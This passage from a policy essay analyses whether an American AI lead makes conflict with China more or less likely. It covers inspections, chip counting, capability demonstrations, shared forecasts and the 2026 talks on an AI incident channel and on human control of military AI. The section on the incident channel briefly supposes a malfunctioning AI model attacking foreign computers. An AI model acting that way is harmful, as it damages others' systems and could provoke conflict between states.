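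Openness could then raise or lower the risk of an attack, depending partly on what inspectors found. If Chinese leaders thought that American laboratories were ten years from superintelligence, and inspectors found that they were only two years away, the two governments' estimates would be closer together, but an attack would be more likely. Inspectors might instead find that the laboratories were further away than Beijing feared, which would be reassuring.

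This objection carries more weight if leaders believe AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right that it cannot, the weaker state does not need to rely on promises for its survival and has much less reason to attack. But Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it merely believed its deterrent was about to fail. He adds that the United States and the Soviet Union had years to learn how to live with nuclear weapons, while the balance in AI could change within weeks.

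A weaker state's attack might also fail, because, as Mueller notes, the American AI industry is so large and varied that a few small strikes would not cripple it. A limited attack would probably gain the weaker state little time, and an effective one would risk a major war. Still, he recalls that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the AI race. The leading state might also attack to stop others from catching up.

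China does not seem close to such desperation. Kyle Chan told Congress that its policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching AGI. If he is right, an American lead in the best models probably frightens them less than it would frighten Americans in their place.

### Comparing strength without fighting

Simmel thought that opponents could very often learn their relative strength only by fighting. There are some peaceful ways to compare strength in AI, but most of them measure the size of a lead better than its value in war.

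**Public evaluations** measure how well a model performs a fixed set of tasks. Independent testers can correct a developer's exaggerations, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. But a government that wants to hide its strength can withhold its best model, and the tests cannot show whether an army could use a model well.

**Demonstrations** can prove that a capability works. In 1945 American officials considered showing Japan an atomic explosion in an uninhabited place, but decided against it, partly because a failed test would have encouraged the Japanese to fight on. A state can also use a demonstration to exaggerate its strength. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same bombers past foreign observers more than once, which added to American fears of a bomber gap.

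Having an AI model break into a well-defended computer in front of foreign officials would be harder to fake than a fly-past. But it would also show them which weakness to repair. Lindsay saw the same difficulty in threats to use such a model. Governments would therefore tend to demonstrate capabilities they could do without, and their rivals would have to guess at the rest.

Inspectors could find out how much compute a country has and what it is doing with it. Brundage thinks this is feasible for the most advanced systems because only a few companies make the best chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors would try to account for as much compute as possible, to reduce the "dark compute" whose use nobody can explain. If they could account for 90 of every 100 chips, a secret project could use at most the other ten. Special hardware might also let inspectors confirm certain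 facts about a model without seeing the model itself.

Even a perfect count of chips would miss the algorithms, which determine how much a developer gets out of each chip. Governments also have good reasons to refuse inspection. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that it could expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses, and that civilian and military AI are too alike for inspectors to tell apart easily. In earlier arms control, nuclear inspections became possible only after years of research and negotiation, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned them. The methods Brundage describes for AI were still mostly research proposals in 2025.

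**Forecasts that both sides trust** would come closest to replacing war as a test of relative strength, because they could estimate who would win and how great the losses would be. Kreps imagines governments and companies building separate AI simulations to common standards and comparing the results. She thinks even partial agreement about the likely consequences of a blockade, for example, would give diplomats a basis for negotiation.

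A simulation of a war would need accurate information about both armies, and each government would have the usual reasons to misrepresent its own. If each used its own secret data, two sound simulations could give opposite answers. Fearon adds that forecasts of such a war can't be checked against real cases, so it would be very hard to tell a good forecast from a misleading one. Carroll and Kenkel could test their score on many past disputes, but there is no similar record of wars between nuclear powers with advanced AI.

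Independent testing and counting chips seem the most practical of these methods, since states already do both from a distance. However, they would not settle how much a lead would help in war, which Washington and Beijing seem more likely to disagree about.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments began to discuss AI formally in September 2026. On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side warn the other about serious AI incidents. The discussion did not cover export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the meeting on AI the first such dialogue and described it as part of the countries' trade talks.

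Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and he and President Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This could be a first step towards a shared measure of AI capability. But governments that use the same tests still don't know who is ahead if they keep their scores secret.

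The plan for the incident channel was also vague. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel could help if a malfunctioning model attacked foreign computers and its owners wanted to explain that they had not ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the message alone would prove little. To be believed, the owners might have to shut the model down or let outsiders examine it.

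Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

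The pledge would reduce the danger of Brundage's flash war if both sides kept it, but it would not bring their estimates of relative strength closer together. Neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping it, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that does not.

Meanwhile, the United States was trying to extend its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reported that Bessent wanted American laboratories to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that he thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. The restrictions might make China's compute easier to estimate, because less of it would be hidden in other countries. They are also evidence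 to Beijing that Washington intends to widen the gap. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### When a clear lead helps

A clear AI lead should make agreement easier if it is fairly stable and both governments roughly agree on how much it would help in a war. The leading state must also demand only what its rival can give up while still being able to resist further demands. Secure nuclear forces on both sides help, because the weaker state can accept being behind without trusting the stronger one with its survival. For the same reason, the weaker state will concede less than one without nuclear weapons would.

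A clear lead does not help much if the governments agree about whose models are better but not about what the models could do in a war. It also does little to prevent sabotage or cyberattacks, which a government may think worth trying even if it knows it is weaker. It is dangerous if the leading state thinks it is safe from retaliation, or if the weaker state thinks it is about to lose its deterrent.

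In late 2026 the American lead in AI met only some of the conditions for a safe lead. Most experts on both sides accepted that American models were better, and both countries had nuclear weapons that AI seemed unlikely to neutralise. But the size of the lead kept changing, and nobody had measured its military value. If Chinese leaders came to share the view of some Americans that the best AI will determine which country dominates this century, the two governments would agree more closely about the lead's value, but China would have a stronger reason to act before the lead grew.
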